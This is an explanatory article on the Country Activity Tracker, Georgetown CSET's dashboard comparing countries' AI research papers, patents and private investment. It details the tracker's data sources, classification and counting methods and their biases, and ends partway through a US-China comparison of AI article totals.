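# The Country Activity Tracker: how Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory compares nations' AI research, patents and investment

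## What the Country Activity Tracker is and what it measures

The Country Activity Tracker (CAT) is a free online dashboard that compares countries by their research papers and patents in artificial intelligence (AI) and by private investment in AI companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University, built the tracker and released it in August 2022. CSET now runs it as part of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), its public platform for data on new technologies.

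Using menus across the top of the screen, the user picks a dataset (research, patents, or companies and investment), then one or more countries, then a subfield of AI. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the tracker, the country menu includes individual states, some territories, regions such as Africa and Oceania, and political groups such as NATO and the European Union. A user who picks NATO can view each member separately or tick a box to combine them into one figure. The tables update with each choice, and the user can save a view by copying the browser's address.

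The subfield menu starts at "all AI", and its narrower options depend on the dataset. The tracker divides papers into research areas such as computer vision, patents into themes such as transportation or energy management, and companies into lines of business such as finance or education. Because these lists differ, a user cannot always follow one subfield across all three.

Each view has trends over time, a table of links between countries, and a top-ten list:

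| View | Main figures | Links between countries | Top-ten list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI articles, and citations to them | Papers with authors in more than one country | Authors with the most citations |
| Patents | AI patent applications and granted patents | Inventions filed at more than one patent office | Patent owners with the most grants |
| Companies and investment | Disclosed investment, and a larger total that adds estimates for secret deals | Deals with at least one investor from a given foreign country | Companies that raised the most money |

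*Keeping up with AI around the world*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's short tour of the tracker, shows some typical uses. It compares computer vision research in the United States, China, France and Japan, and AI patents in the life sciences at the American and Chinese patent offices. It also identifies the countries whose researchers write most often with Southeast Asian authors, and lists the Southeast Asian AI companies that had raised the most venture capital since 2010, with Singapore's well ahead. The tracker is best suited to narrow questions like these, each about one kind of activity.

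### Why CSET built it

Husanjot Chahal, Jennifer Melot, Sara Abdulla, Zachary Arnold and Ilya Rahkovsky developed the tracker. On the tracker's original site, CSET said it started the project partly because existing indices of national AI activity answered only some of the questions a policymaker might ask, such as how a country is doing relative to others, which research areas it collaborates in, and with whom. CSET also objected that most discussion treated AI as a single field. A country can be strong in one branch of research and weak in another, and its startups may concentrate on healthcare and neglect agriculture. CSET thought such detail could help governments draft cooperation agreements or judge the competition in a market.

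On its publication page for the tracker, CSET said the tool could be used to examine a country's own AI sector, compare it with others, and find opportunities for joint work. Cooperation was therefore part of the purpose from the start, although most people now cite the tracker when discussing competition between the United States and China.

The tracker gives no overall score. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the downloadable dataset behind the dashboard, has separate tables for articles, citations, patent applications, granted patents and investment, and no column combines them. Stanford University's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), by contrast, uses 42 indicators to rank up to 36 countries. Its ranking for 2023 put the United States first by a wide margin, followed by China and the United Kingdom.

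CSET does not combine the tracker's measures into a single ranking of countries. A single ranking would be easier to quote, but it would require deciding how many patents are worth one widely used paper, and a different choice can reorder the countries. The tracker therefore can't show who is ahead in AI overall. If a news story says the tracker ranks a country first, that can only mean first on one particular measure.

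### Papers, patents and investment as signals

The team explained its choice of measures in the methodology it published with the 2022 version, CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*. Scientific publications indicate a country's research strength. Patents show research turning into inventions that companies can build products on. Investment in privately held companies, mostly startups, gives some idea of the private sector's health and growth. All three measures are also practical to use because they leave dated public or commercial records that a computer can sort by country.

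A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier paper. Counting papers gives a trivial article the same weight as an important one, so analysts also count citations as a rough sign of how much other researchers used the work. Citations take years to build up. ETO warns that its citation figures for recent years are probably incomplete, and it has not yet worked out by how much.

Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a patent as an exchange in which the inventor publishes how the invention works and gets the right to stop others from using it for a limited time, typically 20 years from filing in the United States. The inventor requests that right in a patent application, which most patent systems keep confidential for 18 months and then publish. An examiner checks, among other things, whether the invention is new, useful and non-obvious, often in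 a long negotiation with the applicant. If the examiner approves, the office issues a patent grant, and only then can the owner enforce the patent.

A patent application indicates that someone thought an invention worth filing, and a grant indicates that an examiner approved it. When Thomas and Murdick wrote, it took just under two years on average to go from application to grant at the US patent office. In China, applicants could wait up to three years before requesting an examination, so the process took anywhere from less than two years to more than four. A count of recent grants will therefore miss many inventions that patent offices later approve.

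Thomas and Murdick see an advantage in patents over research budgets, because patents measure what research produces rather than what goes into it. But some real advances in AI will never be patented, because patent law treats algorithms as abstract ideas and requires an applicant to show something more than the algorithm itself.

Unlike research and patents, investment reflects what investors expect from a company more than what the company has achieved. The tracker counts purchases of shares in companies not listed on a stock exchange, such as venture capital deals, using data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies.

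CSET does not claim that any of these measures amounts to leadership. Its *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* states that research output is not the same as innovation, and that the difference is greatest in fields where militaries or companies dominate and publish less. It gives this as the reason for looking at patents, investment and other evidence alongside papers. Combining them only partly solves the problem, because a company that keeps its methods secret will probably neither publish nor patent them.

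### Versions, and how current the figures are

*CSET Launches Tool for Exploration of Global AI Ecosystem* (Hunter, 2022) announced the tracker on the Computing Community Consortium's blog on August 18, 2022. The post repeated CSET's caution that the tracker was a beta version, that it left out some indicators important to AI development, and that some countries had data in only one or two of the three views. As of November 2021, CSET had research data for 217 countries and territories, patent data from 52 countries' patent offices, and data on at least one AI company in each of 130 countries.

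The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) opened the same year. The tracker was one of its first three resources, along with a map of scientific research and a guide to the semiconductor supply chain. In its launch announcement, ETO credited the Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy with funding the platform.

The change log in ETO's user guide lists a change to the list of AI subfields on October 19, 2022, and major data updates on November 22, 2023 and October 6, 2025. Both data updates followed changes to the Merged Academic Corpus, the collection of scholarly articles from which CSET draws its research figures. If a number copied from the tracker in early 2023 differs from one copied in 2026, part of the difference may therefore come from changes in CSET's database rather than in the country. It is safer to take the figures for both years from the same release.

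In December 2024 CSET made the tracker's data public. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Direct access to our data* announced several open datasets, including the two the tracker uses, Country AI Activity Metrics and a companion dataset on cross-border research. CSET's original terms had prohibited automated copying from the dashboard, so the release made it much easier for others to build on the figures.

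The tool is still online. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) listed it on its home page in early December 2026, seven months after closing two of its other tools. It is less clear how current the data are. ETO says it updates them at least once a quarter, but in mid-2026 the dashboard, ETO's *CAT*, showed a "last updated" date of December 11, 2025. That date may refer to the software.

The years the tracker's data cover matter more than the date of its last update. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses the tracker's dataset as retrieved on April 27, 2026, covers 2016 to 2024. The matching patent chart, *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), stops at 2021 because some patent offices take years to publish new filings. Based on that release, a reader in late 2026 has research figures about two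 years old and usable patent figures about five years old.

### What the tracker leaves out

The tracker has no figures on computing power, meaning the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI systems. It also doesn't cover government spending on AI, the number of AI models that a country's companies and universities have released, or how many people and businesses use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers some of these topics, with sections on notable models, global computing capacity and data centers.

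The investment view also leaves out all publicly traded companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, can add papers and patents to the American totals, but its spending on data centers does not appear in the tracker.

The tracker has no measure of talent, although descriptions of it often list talent among the subjects covered. The closest thing is the list of top ten authors in the research view. To make that list, ETO adds up the citations to the articles each author released while working at an organization in the country, and keeps the ten authors with the highest totals. It excludes anyone with fewer than five articles in the past ten years. An author who has worked in both the United States and Japan can appear on both countries' lists, with each list counting only the articles released while the author worked in that country. The affiliation beside each name is the organization where the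 author earned the most citations, which may not be the current employer.

The method has changed since the first release. In 2022, CSET started by ranking authors by the number of papers they had published since 2010, and used citations in a later step. Prolific authors with few citations had a better chance of being listed under that method, so an author who has since dropped off a list may have done so only because the method changed.

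These data can't measure a country's AI workforce. The list stops at ten names, however many AI researchers a country has. It favors people whose papers have had years to collect citations, and it misses engineers who build AI systems without publishing. A researcher who emigrates can stay on the old country's list because of past work. ETO advises against using the tracker to research individual authors, since the data on them may contain errors or gaps.

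The Emerging Technology Observatory's Private-Sector AI Indicators dataset does count AI workers, but by company. According to its *Documentation*, the data firm Revelio Labs collects public LinkedIn profiles and sorts people's jobs into 1,000 standard roles. CSET's researchers picked out the technical roles, then narrowed them to jobs in data science or technical research. If such a job requires a degree, the worker must also hold a relevant one, such as a bachelor's in computer science or a doctorate related to AI.

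Adding up these company figures would not give a usable comparison of countries. The dataset covers only hundreds of companies and assigns each to the country of its headquarters, so an American firm's engineers in India would count toward the American total. LinkedIn is also blocked in China and Russia, and ETO urges extreme caution with the figures for companies outside the United States. The worker counts date from late 2024 and will not be updated, because ETO archived the dataset on May 11, 2026. It closed PARAT, the company dashboard that used the data, the same day. ETO said in *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* (2026) that it wanted to concentrate on its remaining tools.

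One of those tools, PATHWISE, which ETO released in October 2025, is about talent. Its *Documentation* describes maps of AI and cybersecurity jobs, job postings and graduates. The maps cover only American states and metropolitan areas.

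## How AI research papers and citations are counted

The tracker's research figures come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles that CSET assembles from several databases. CSET collects each paper, merges it with any duplicates, labels it as AI or not, identifies the countries where its authors worked, and adds it to those countries' totals for the year. Papers can drop out at each step, and some countries lose more than others.

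### Collecting papers and removing duplicates

According to ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* documentation, an "article" can be a peer-reviewed publication, a working paper or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). Software normally gathers new records every week from five sources. The Lens, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover research in general. arXiv is an open repository of papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and Papers with Code specializes in machine learning.

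The tracker's own page doesn't match this list. There the Emerging Technology Observatory credits "Clarivate Web of Science and other sources", although Web of Science, a commercial database, is not among the five. The history of the corpus suggests why:

| Date | Sources in the corpus |
|---|---|
| 2022 to July 2023 | Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), arXiv, Papers with Code |
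| December 2024 | Web of Science, The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv, Papers with Code |
| Current documentation | The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv, Papers with Code |

*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) gives the December 2024 list of data sources, which is the current list plus Web of Science. The corpus's change log records an update to the data sources on October 16, 2025, but doesn't name them. CSET probably dropped Web of Science then and left the old credit on the tracker's page. But that page's "last updated" date is later, so the dashboard may still use some Web of Science data.

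The same paper often appears in several databases, or as both a preprint and a journal article. To find duplicates, ETO first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It sets aside records whose title, abstract or DOI (a publication's standard identification code) occurs more than ten times, because these tend to be generic and cause false matches. It then treats two records as one article if they meet any of these conditions:

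- They share at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references, DOI.
- They share one of those four, and also the year or the authors' last names.
- They have the same year, and their combined titles and abstracts are nearly identical. Software checks this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the text, which may differ in at most two places.

ETO chose these rules by testing several versions on pairs of records that people had already sorted into true and false duplicates. The rules work less well on records with little information, or when one database has a title in English and another has it in Chinese, so ETO probably still counts some papers twice. When merged records have different years, ETO uses the earliest, so a December 2022 preprint that a journal published in 2023 counts toward 2022.

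### Deciding which papers are about AI

Researchers have no agreed list of AI papers, so CSET bases its definition on arXiv's subject tags. Authors choose these tags when they post papers, and volunteer editors review them. CSET treats an arXiv paper as AI if it has at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, robotics, multiagent systems, or computation and language. It uses these papers to train a classifier, a model that predicts from a paper's title and abstract whether it would get one of the six tags on arXiv. CSET then runs the classifier on the rest of the corpus to identify other AI papers.

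Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of the papers it labels AI that really are AI, and recall is the share of all the real AI papers that it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two and is low if either one is low.

CSET's first classifier dates from 2019. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, built it on SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. On arXiv papers held out of training, it had 83% precision and 85% recall, for an F1 of 84%. A search for 100 keywords, which CSET had used before, had 76% precision but only 43% recall. The keyword search also did worse on older papers, because the field's vocabulary had changed. Separate classifiers for single subjects had F1 scores ranging from 59% for machine learning to 86% for language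 processing.

The current classifier uses SPECTER, a newer language model that also learned from the citations between papers. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) reported 89% precision and 87% recall, for an F1 of 88%. Their test set had about 234,000 arXiv papers, about 37,000 of them tagged as AI. At those rates, the classifier would find about 32,300 of the AI papers, miss about 4,800, and wrongly add about 4,000. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the total would be about 2% too low.

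The classifier's performance outside arXiv is less clear. Schoeberl and colleagues tested it on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, almost all of which should count as AI. It identified 81% of them, compared with 50% for keywords. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) used a smaller set of papers from the same conferences, and their SPECTER classifier identified 73%. The rate was 93% at one language-processing conference but only 21% at two others, on web research and information retrieval. Some of the misses are reasonable, such as a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.

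These tests provide little evidence of how well the classifier works on AI papers in medicine or agriculture, which Dunham and colleagues gave as examples of topics that arXiv doesn't cover. The classifier also often has little text to process. Across all fields and years, ETO has no abstract for 51% of the articles in its corpus.

The labelling method also affects comparisons between countries. Schoeberl and colleagues ran four methods on the same 72 million publications. About 5 million counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000 under all four. The share of AI papers with an author at a Chinese institution ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, and was 38% with the arXiv classifier. The American share stayed at 13% or 14%. If two organizations' estimates of China's share differ by a few percentage points, their labelling methods alone may explain the difference.

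Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the tracker can assign one article to as many as three subfields. The subfield counts therefore add up to more than the total number of papers. In the 2022 version, CSET put each paper only in the field where it scored highest, so that version's subfield figures can't be compared with later ones.

### Assigning papers to countries

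The tracker counts a paper for a country if at least one author listed an affiliation with an organization there, regardless of the author's nationality. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives the example of a professor from Chicago who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her earlier papers stay in the American total, and her new ones count for Japan. Papers by a Chinese citizen at Stanford likewise count toward the American total.

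To find an organization's country, ETO looks it up in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions. If the organization isn't there, ETO uses its own matching software. ETO still can't identify a country for 28% of the distinct organizations in the corpus, and 21% of articles have no author data.

A paper with no known country is missing from every national total. Schoeberl and colleagues couldn't identify a country for 18% of the papers that their arXiv classifier labelled as AI. This could skew comparisons, because countries probably lose different proportions of their papers. The share with no identified country was 35% for papers on arXiv, where American and European authors are much more common than Chinese ones, and 13% for papers from the top AI conferences. The totals may therefore omit more American and European preprints than Chinese ones, although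 nobody can check this without knowing where the authors worked.

### Papers with authors in several countries

The tracker uses whole counting, which gives each country represented on a paper full credit for it. A paper by two French authors and one Spanish author adds one to France's total and one to Spain's. The alternative is fractional counting, which divides credit for the paper among the countries.

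Suppose the world publishes 100 AI papers in a year. Forty have authors only in China, 30 have authors only in the United States, and 10 have authors in both. The remaining 20 each come from a single other country.

| | Whole counting | Share of the 100 papers | Share of the summed counts | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50 | 50% | 45.5% | 45 |
| United States | 40 | 40% | 36.4% | 35 |
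| Other countries | 20 | 20% | 18.2% | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 110% | 100% | 100 |

China had a part in 50 of the 100 papers, and whole counting shows this correctly. But the national counts add up to 110, because each joint paper is counted twice. Dividing China's 50 by 110 gives 45.5%, which is its share of all the credits countries received, not its share of the papers.

This affects Our World in Data, one of the most accessible versions of the data, which calculates its world and regional totals by adding up CSET's country figures. In the example, its world total would be 110, and China's share of that total would be 45.5%. A paper with authors in five countries would add five to the world total. If researchers began to work with foreign colleagues more often, the total would rise even if they published no more papers. A paper by a French and a German author likewise counts twice in Europe's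 total. Papers with no known country are missing from the sum, which lowers the world total.

CSET prefers whole counting because outsiders can't observe how much each author contributed to a paper. Whole counting also reflects that both countries took part in the work. Fractional counting is better for shares because its national figures add up to the number of papers, but it requires an assumption about how to divide credit for joint papers. The example divides it equally between the two countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that publishes its own technology comparisons, instead weights countries by their number of authors, so China would get three quarters of the credit for a paper with three authors in China and one in the United States.

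In the example, China leads by 10 papers under either method, because the joint papers add the same amount to both countries' totals. Its percentage lead grows slightly under fractional counting, from 25% to about 29%. Splitting joint papers reduces a country's total by a larger percentage when they make up more of its output. Among highly cited AI papers, this affects the United States more than China. CSET found that about 28% of the American papers in 2021 were joint work with China, compared with about 17% of the Chinese ones.

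### Citations and recent years

Most of the source databases list each article's references. ETO matches these references to the merged articles in the corpus and counts how often each article is cited. A country's citation total for a year is the number of citations to all the AI articles its institutions published that year. Whole counting applies here too, so if a joint Chinese and American paper has 1,000 citations, each country gets 1,000. The totals include citations from a country's own researchers.

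The year in this table is the year the cited paper was published, so the figure for 2018 includes citations from 2025 and can keep growing. To compare papers of different ages, ETO also ranks each article against all others from the same year and calls those in the top 10% highly cited.

Like recent citation figures, recent paper counts are too low, because databases take time to add new publications. As a rough and conservative rule, ETO treats the most recent two years as possibly incomplete. In late 2026, an apparent drop in a country's 2025 output would more likely reflect this delay than a real decline. In the downloadable dataset, the yearly tables for papers, patents and investment have a column marking the years ETO considers materially complete. The citation table does not have one yet, but ETO plans to add it.

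### The loss of Chinese sources

The largest known bias in the paper counts concerns China. *Counting AI Research* (2022) explains that CSET's other sources were mostly in English, so it originally added CNKI, a major Chinese database, to include research in Chinese. The classifier reads only English, so the first version of the tracker also counted papers that contained certain English or Chinese key phrases.

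CSET has since lost access to CNKI. ETO says that it and many other organizations outside China can no longer get the Chinese sources it once had, but gives no date. CNKI was still in the corpus in July 2023 and was gone by December 2024. The change log lists new data sources on November 22, 2023, which may be when CSET switched away from CNKI.

The tracker now misses two groups of Chinese papers. Some are in journals that none of the remaining databases cover. Others are in the corpus but have no English title or abstract, so the classifier isn't run on them. Figures from Schoeberl and colleagues, who worked while CNKI was still available, suggest that the first group is larger. Of the papers their keyword search identified as AI, 26% had a title or abstract in Chinese, but 96% had one in English, so at most 4% had neither in English. Both percentages are rough, because the search used 104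 English terms and 35 Chinese ones, and the study left out papers with no citation links.

Leaving out articles in Chinese understates China's output relative to that of the United States. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which uses the same corpus, says that the counts for Chinese organizations would probably be higher if these articles were included. If the tracker shows China ahead in the number of papers, the real lead is probably larger, and if it shows China slightly behind in some subfield, the missing papers could account for the gap.

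The missing journals also contained references to other Chinese papers, so losing them probably lowers China's citation total. But it could raise China's average citations per paper if the missing papers were rarely cited. The gap may matter little to someone interested only in the most influential work, since researchers who want an international audience usually publish in English.

The change is also a reason to take all the years in a comparison from one release. Suppose an early release included 100 Chinese papers for some year, 20 of which were only in CNKI. A later release would show 80 for the same year. If China's output grew by 25% the following year, the later release would show 100 for that year. Anyone who took the first year from the old release and the second from the new one would see 100 for both, and conclude that Chinese research had stopped growing.

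Readers who want a longer series can easily make the mistake of joining early years from one release to later years from another, because each release covers a different period. Our World in Data's April 2025 release covered 2014 to 2022, its October 2025 release covered 2015 to 2023, and its April 2026 release covered 2016 to 2024. The labels also hid a gap in coverage. Both 2025 releases were still labeled as covering publications in English and Chinese, although the data no longer included CNKI, and Our World in Data disclosed only in the 2026 release that papers without an English title or abstract were missing. The Emerging Technology Observatory numbers its downloadable releases (the one from December 17, 2024 is version 1.2.0), so anyone who quotes a figure can also give the version.

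## How AI patents and private investment are counted

The tracker's patent and investment figures come from different databases than its research figures, and CSET assigns them to countries by different rules. A paper counts for every country where one of its authors worked. An invention normally counts only for the country where someone first applied to patent it, and an investment counts for the country where the company receiving it has its headquarters.

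### Finding AI patents

CSET developed its method for identifying AI patents with 1790 Analytics, a patent analysis firm. The records come from that firm and two large patent databases, The Lens and PATSTAT. Patent offices label inventions with standard classification codes, and the method searches for a combination of keywords and these codes. Thomas and Murdick adapted the lists of codes and keywords from a study by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents, and tightened them to get a smaller set of patents.

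Other researchers define AI inventions differently. Thomas and Murdick found 155,770 from January 2000 to March 2020. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, used their own selection of codes and found 257,680 from 1980 to 2019. The periods differ, but the different definitions probably explain part of the gap. CSET's collection has since grown to more than 360,000 inventions.

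Many of these inventions apply AI to other fields. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Clusters* sorted patents from all fields into groups of related inventions and found that 26.5% of the groups contained at least one AI patent. One of those groups is about detecting when a person has fallen.

The tracker sorts AI patents by technique, function and industry, and one patent can appear under several headings. CSET gives the example of a patent for a self-driving car that uses machine learning to recognize speech and communicate securely. The patent could count under machine learning, speech processing, transportation and telecommunications, so the totals for these fields can't be added together.

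### One invention, one country

A patent protects an invention only in the territory of the office that grants it, so a company that wants to sell a product in five countries may file five applications. The tracker counts the invention once by grouping every application and grant for it into a patent family. The data covers 52 patent offices, including regional ones such as the European Patent Office.

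The tracker dates each patent family by its first application anywhere and credits it to the country or regional office that received that application, called the priority country. Suppose an engineer applies to patent a robot at the European Patent Office in 2018 and in China in 2019, and the European office grants the patent in 2021. The tracker counts these three documents as one granted patent for the European Patent Office in 2018. The Chinese application counts toward China only in the cross-filing table, which shows where inventors later sought protection.

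This rule makes individual European countries look less active than they are. Our World in Data (2026) lists the European Patent Organization, which runs the office, separately from Germany and France. A patent that a German company files first at the European office therefore does not count toward Germany's total.

The Emerging Technology Observatory counts a patent family as granted if any office has granted at least one patent in it. If an inventor files first in China and only the American office approves the patent, the tracker adds a granted patent to China's total.

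### Does first filing show where an invention comes from?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) says in its dashboard guide that the place where a patent is first filed is "generally considered a good proxy" for who owns it. But ETO warns in its dataset guide that the figures can't be used to tell how many AI patents Americans own, because about half of the applications filed in the United States come from abroad.

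The second statement overstates the problem. In the half of American patent applications that come from abroad, many cover inventions that their owners had already filed at home. If a Japanese carmaker files in Japan and then in the United States, the tracker correctly credits the invention to Japan. It credits the wrong country only when inventors file first abroad, as an Indian startup might if most of its customers were American.

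Thomas and Murdick checked the priority country of 7,335 machine learning patent applications published in 2019. It matched the owner's country in 85% of cases and the first-named inventor's country in 81%. The owner's and inventor's countries matched each other in only 81.5% of cases, so neither is a perfect standard. Alibaba, for example, holds some patents through a company in the Cayman Islands, and IBM may patent work from its laboratories in China.

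The match rate could vary widely between countries and still average 85%. In 2019, domestic applicants filed almost 90% of invention patent applications in China, compared with 48% of applications in the United States. If half of the sample had been filed first in China and 95% of that half matched the owner's country, the match rate for the other half would be only 75%.

Guidetti and colleagues compared the two approaches on a larger scale, sorting AI inventions first by patent office and then by the applicant's country. China's share rose sharply from the mid-2010s under both methods. When they sorted by applicant, the United States had the largest share through the late 1990s and 2000s, and China then narrowed the gap. They chart these shares without listing percentages, so their study has no match rate to compare with the 85%.

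They tested whether patenting in AI, traditional robots and AI-enhanced robots followed shared long-term trends, comparing three pairs of technologies in each of five economies. Counting patents by the applicant's country instead of by patent office changed five of the 15 results at the usual 5% significance level: two for Europe and one each for the United States, Japan and South Korea. None of China's results changed.

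The study by Guidetti and colleagues is only an approximate test of the tracker's rule, because it assigned each family to the office of its most-cited patent, which may not be where the inventor filed first. A Japanese invention whose American patent received the most citations would count for the United States in their study and for Japan in the tracker. PATSTAT was also missing many applicants' countries, especially for China, Japan and South Korea. The researchers looked these up by hand and kept only the entries they could confirm.

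The evidence suggests that the country of first filing is a better guide to an invention's origin for China than for the United States. Guidetti and colleagues note that a patent filed only in China has a 99.9% probability of having a Chinese applicant. The tracker's American total probably contains a larger share of foreign inventions than its Chinese total. CSET said in 2022 that it was working on figures by inventor nationality, and ETO still describes them as a future addition.

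### Why the patent figures are years old

Most patent offices keep applications secret for 18 months, but that explains only part of the delay in the patent data. Our World in Data used a release of the tracker's data from March 19, 2026. By then, the 18 months had passed for anything filed before mid-September 2024, so if secrecy were the only cause, the figures would be complete through 2023. The series ends in 2021 because some offices are much slower.

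Counts of granted patents take even longer to settle. The dataset counts a grant toward the year of the application, so a patent filed in 2021 and approved in 2025 raises the 2021 figure. This delay particularly affects countries whose patenting grew rapidly in recent years. In Thomas and Murdick's 2020 database, three quarters of the Chinese AI families dated from 2017 or later, and examiners had not yet reached many of them.

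### Do "applications" include granted patents?

ETO's dataset guide is inconsistent about whether patent applications include those later granted. In one part, ETO says that a patent family counts as an application only if it contains no grant. But it also defines the granted column as patents filed in a given year that were "subsequently granted", which makes them sound like a subset of the applications.

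Our World in Data's pages also define patent applications inconsistently. *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025) defines the series as patents first submitted in a country, which any office might later grant. The 2026 page describes applications as "including pending applications", which implies that some are no longer pending. But according to both pages, a family counts as an application only if all its documents are still pending.

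Suppose inventors file 100 inventions in a year, and patent offices eventually grant 40 of them:

| | If applications include granted patents | If they exclude granted patents |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 60 |
| Granted patents | 40 | 40 |
| All inventions | 100 | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| Share granted | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 40 ÷ (60 + 40) = 40% |

If applications already include grants, adding the two columns would count granted patents twice and give 140 inventions. If applications exclude grants, dividing grants by applications would give a misleading success rate of 67%, and a country's application count would fall whenever an office approved one of its patents.

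Users can check the downloadable files for any row with more grants than applications, which would show that applications do not include grants. Without that check, it is safer not to add the two columns together or calculate a success rate from them.

### Which companies and deals count

The investment figures come from Crunchbase, which CSET considers relatively comprehensive and accurate. In 2022, however, CSET cautioned that it knew less about how Crunchbase collects and classifies data than about how the research and patent sources do. The gaps are largest for companies with a low public profile.

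CSET deliberately uses a broad definition of an AI company. In the 2022 version, a company qualified if it met any one of three conditions:

- CSET's keyword search found AI terms in its business description.
- Crunchbase tagged it as an AI company.
- It had at least one AI paper or patent in PARAT, CSET's former company dashboard.

ETO now uses two criteria. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* describes them as keywords and industry tags, so ETO has apparently dropped the third. Under either version, the tracker does not distinguish between a startup developing new machine learning methods and an established business applying existing ones. If a delivery company qualifies as AI-related and raises $200 million, the full amount counts, even if the company spends most of it on vans.

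The tracker assigns each investment to the country where the company has its headquarters and to the year the deal was announced. If a startup has its headquarters in Singapore and all its engineers in China, its funding counts for Singapore.

The investment total includes mergers and acquisitions as well as venture capital and private equity. In an acquisition, the payment normally goes to the company's previous owners, so it may not fund new AI work. A single sale can also distort a year's total. Carta's *How PE firms are investing in AI amid a once-in-a-generation boom* (2026) reports that Cursor, an American AI coding startup, arranged a $60 billion sale in June 2026. If the tracker counts the sale, it could raise the American total for that year by as much as $60 billion.

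Counting acquisitions as investment favors the United States over China. *Tracking AI Investment*, the 2020 CSET report on which the tracker's method is based, found that including them significantly reduced Chinese companies' share of the market. Outside China, acquisitions may have been worth more than venture capital from 2015 to 2019. The report suggests that Chinese restrictions on foreign investment may partly explain the difference.

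### Estimating the value of secret deals

Companies often announce a deal without revealing its value. To estimate total investment, the tracker assigns each of these deals the median value of deals at a similar stage in the same country and year.

Suppose five early-stage companies in one country disclose the size of their funding rounds: $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $40 million. Two similar companies do not disclose theirs. The tracker counts each undisclosed round as $3 million, the median of the disclosed rounds, and so adds $6 million to the disclosed $50 million for an estimated total of $56 million. Using the average, which the $40 million round raises to $10 million, would have added $20 million instead.

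The median keeps one unusual deal from inflating the estimates, but it doesn't account for an unusually large secret deal. It could also be too high if companies tend to publicize large rounds but not small ones.

These estimates make up a large part of the data. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) says that deals with undisclosed amounts are typically around 40% of the total, but not whether that means 40% of the number of deals or of their value. CSET found nearly $40 billion in disclosed investment worldwide for 2019 and thought the true figure could be twice as high.

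A comparison between the United States and China should use the same kind of total, disclosed or estimated, for both. If Chinese companies disclose deal values less often than American companies, the disclosed totals will understate China's share. The estimated totals would correct for some of this, but their accuracy depends on whether the Chinese deals with published values are typical of the rest.

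The dashboard's figures also differ from those in Our World in Data, which adjusts for inflation by converting the amounts to 2021 dollars using American consumer prices.

### Deals with investors from several countries

The cross-border table shows which countries' investors took part in deals, but not how much they contributed. Investors usually buy shares in a company together, and they rarely disclose how much each one paid. The tracker therefore credits each deal's full value to every country with at least one participating investor.

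If American, Japanese and British investors together put $100 million into a French company, the table shows $100 million for each of the three countries. Adding these up would give $300 million, three times what the company received. The American figure would be $100 million even if the American investors had put in only $1 million. France's own investment total still rises by only $100 million.

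The investor's country can also be misleading, because CSET treats an investment fund based in San Francisco as American even if most of its money comes from China. CSET acknowledged in its 2020 report that it could somewhat underestimate Chinese activity because of this assumption and because it counted only publicly disclosed investors.

### Spending the investment total leaves out

The investment total leaves out publicly traded companies, loans, grants, crowdfunding, and companies' internal spending on research and infrastructure. Government money counts if a state investment fund buys shares in a startup, but not if a ministry gives the same startup a grant.

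Large technology companies appear only as investors. If Microsoft buys shares in a private AI startup, the deal counts toward the total of the startup's country. These companies' own spending on data centers doesn't count, although according to Carta, the world's largest companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure.

These omissions affect both the United States and China. The tracker misses internal spending by Alphabet, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, which are all publicly traded. Leaving out grants and state loans probably excludes more of China's spending, because its government plays a larger part in directing the industry. An American lead in the tracker therefore means that private American AI companies attracted more outside investment, but it can't be used to estimate how much more the United States spends on AI overall.

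Excluding public companies could also distort the American trend. Carta reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to list on the stock market. If they do, the tracker will not count the money they raise by selling shares there, so the American total could drop even while both companies raise more than before.

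## What the figures show about the United States and China

China leads the United States in AI papers and AI patents, while American AI companies raise far more private money than Chinese ones. The two countries are closer in citations. Chinese papers now receive more in total, but the average American paper still receives more than the average Chinese one.

### Papers and citations

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, a separate dashboard that ETO last updated on August 11, 2026, has the simplest research comparison. It uses the same corpus as the tracker but combines six years of papers instead of showing each year separately. The tracker's yearly data currently run through 2024 for papers, 2021 for patents and, according to Our World in Data, 2025 for investment.

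For 2019 to 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory gives these totals in the Almanac:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 459,932 | 261,681 |
| Share of all AI articles | 25% | 14% |
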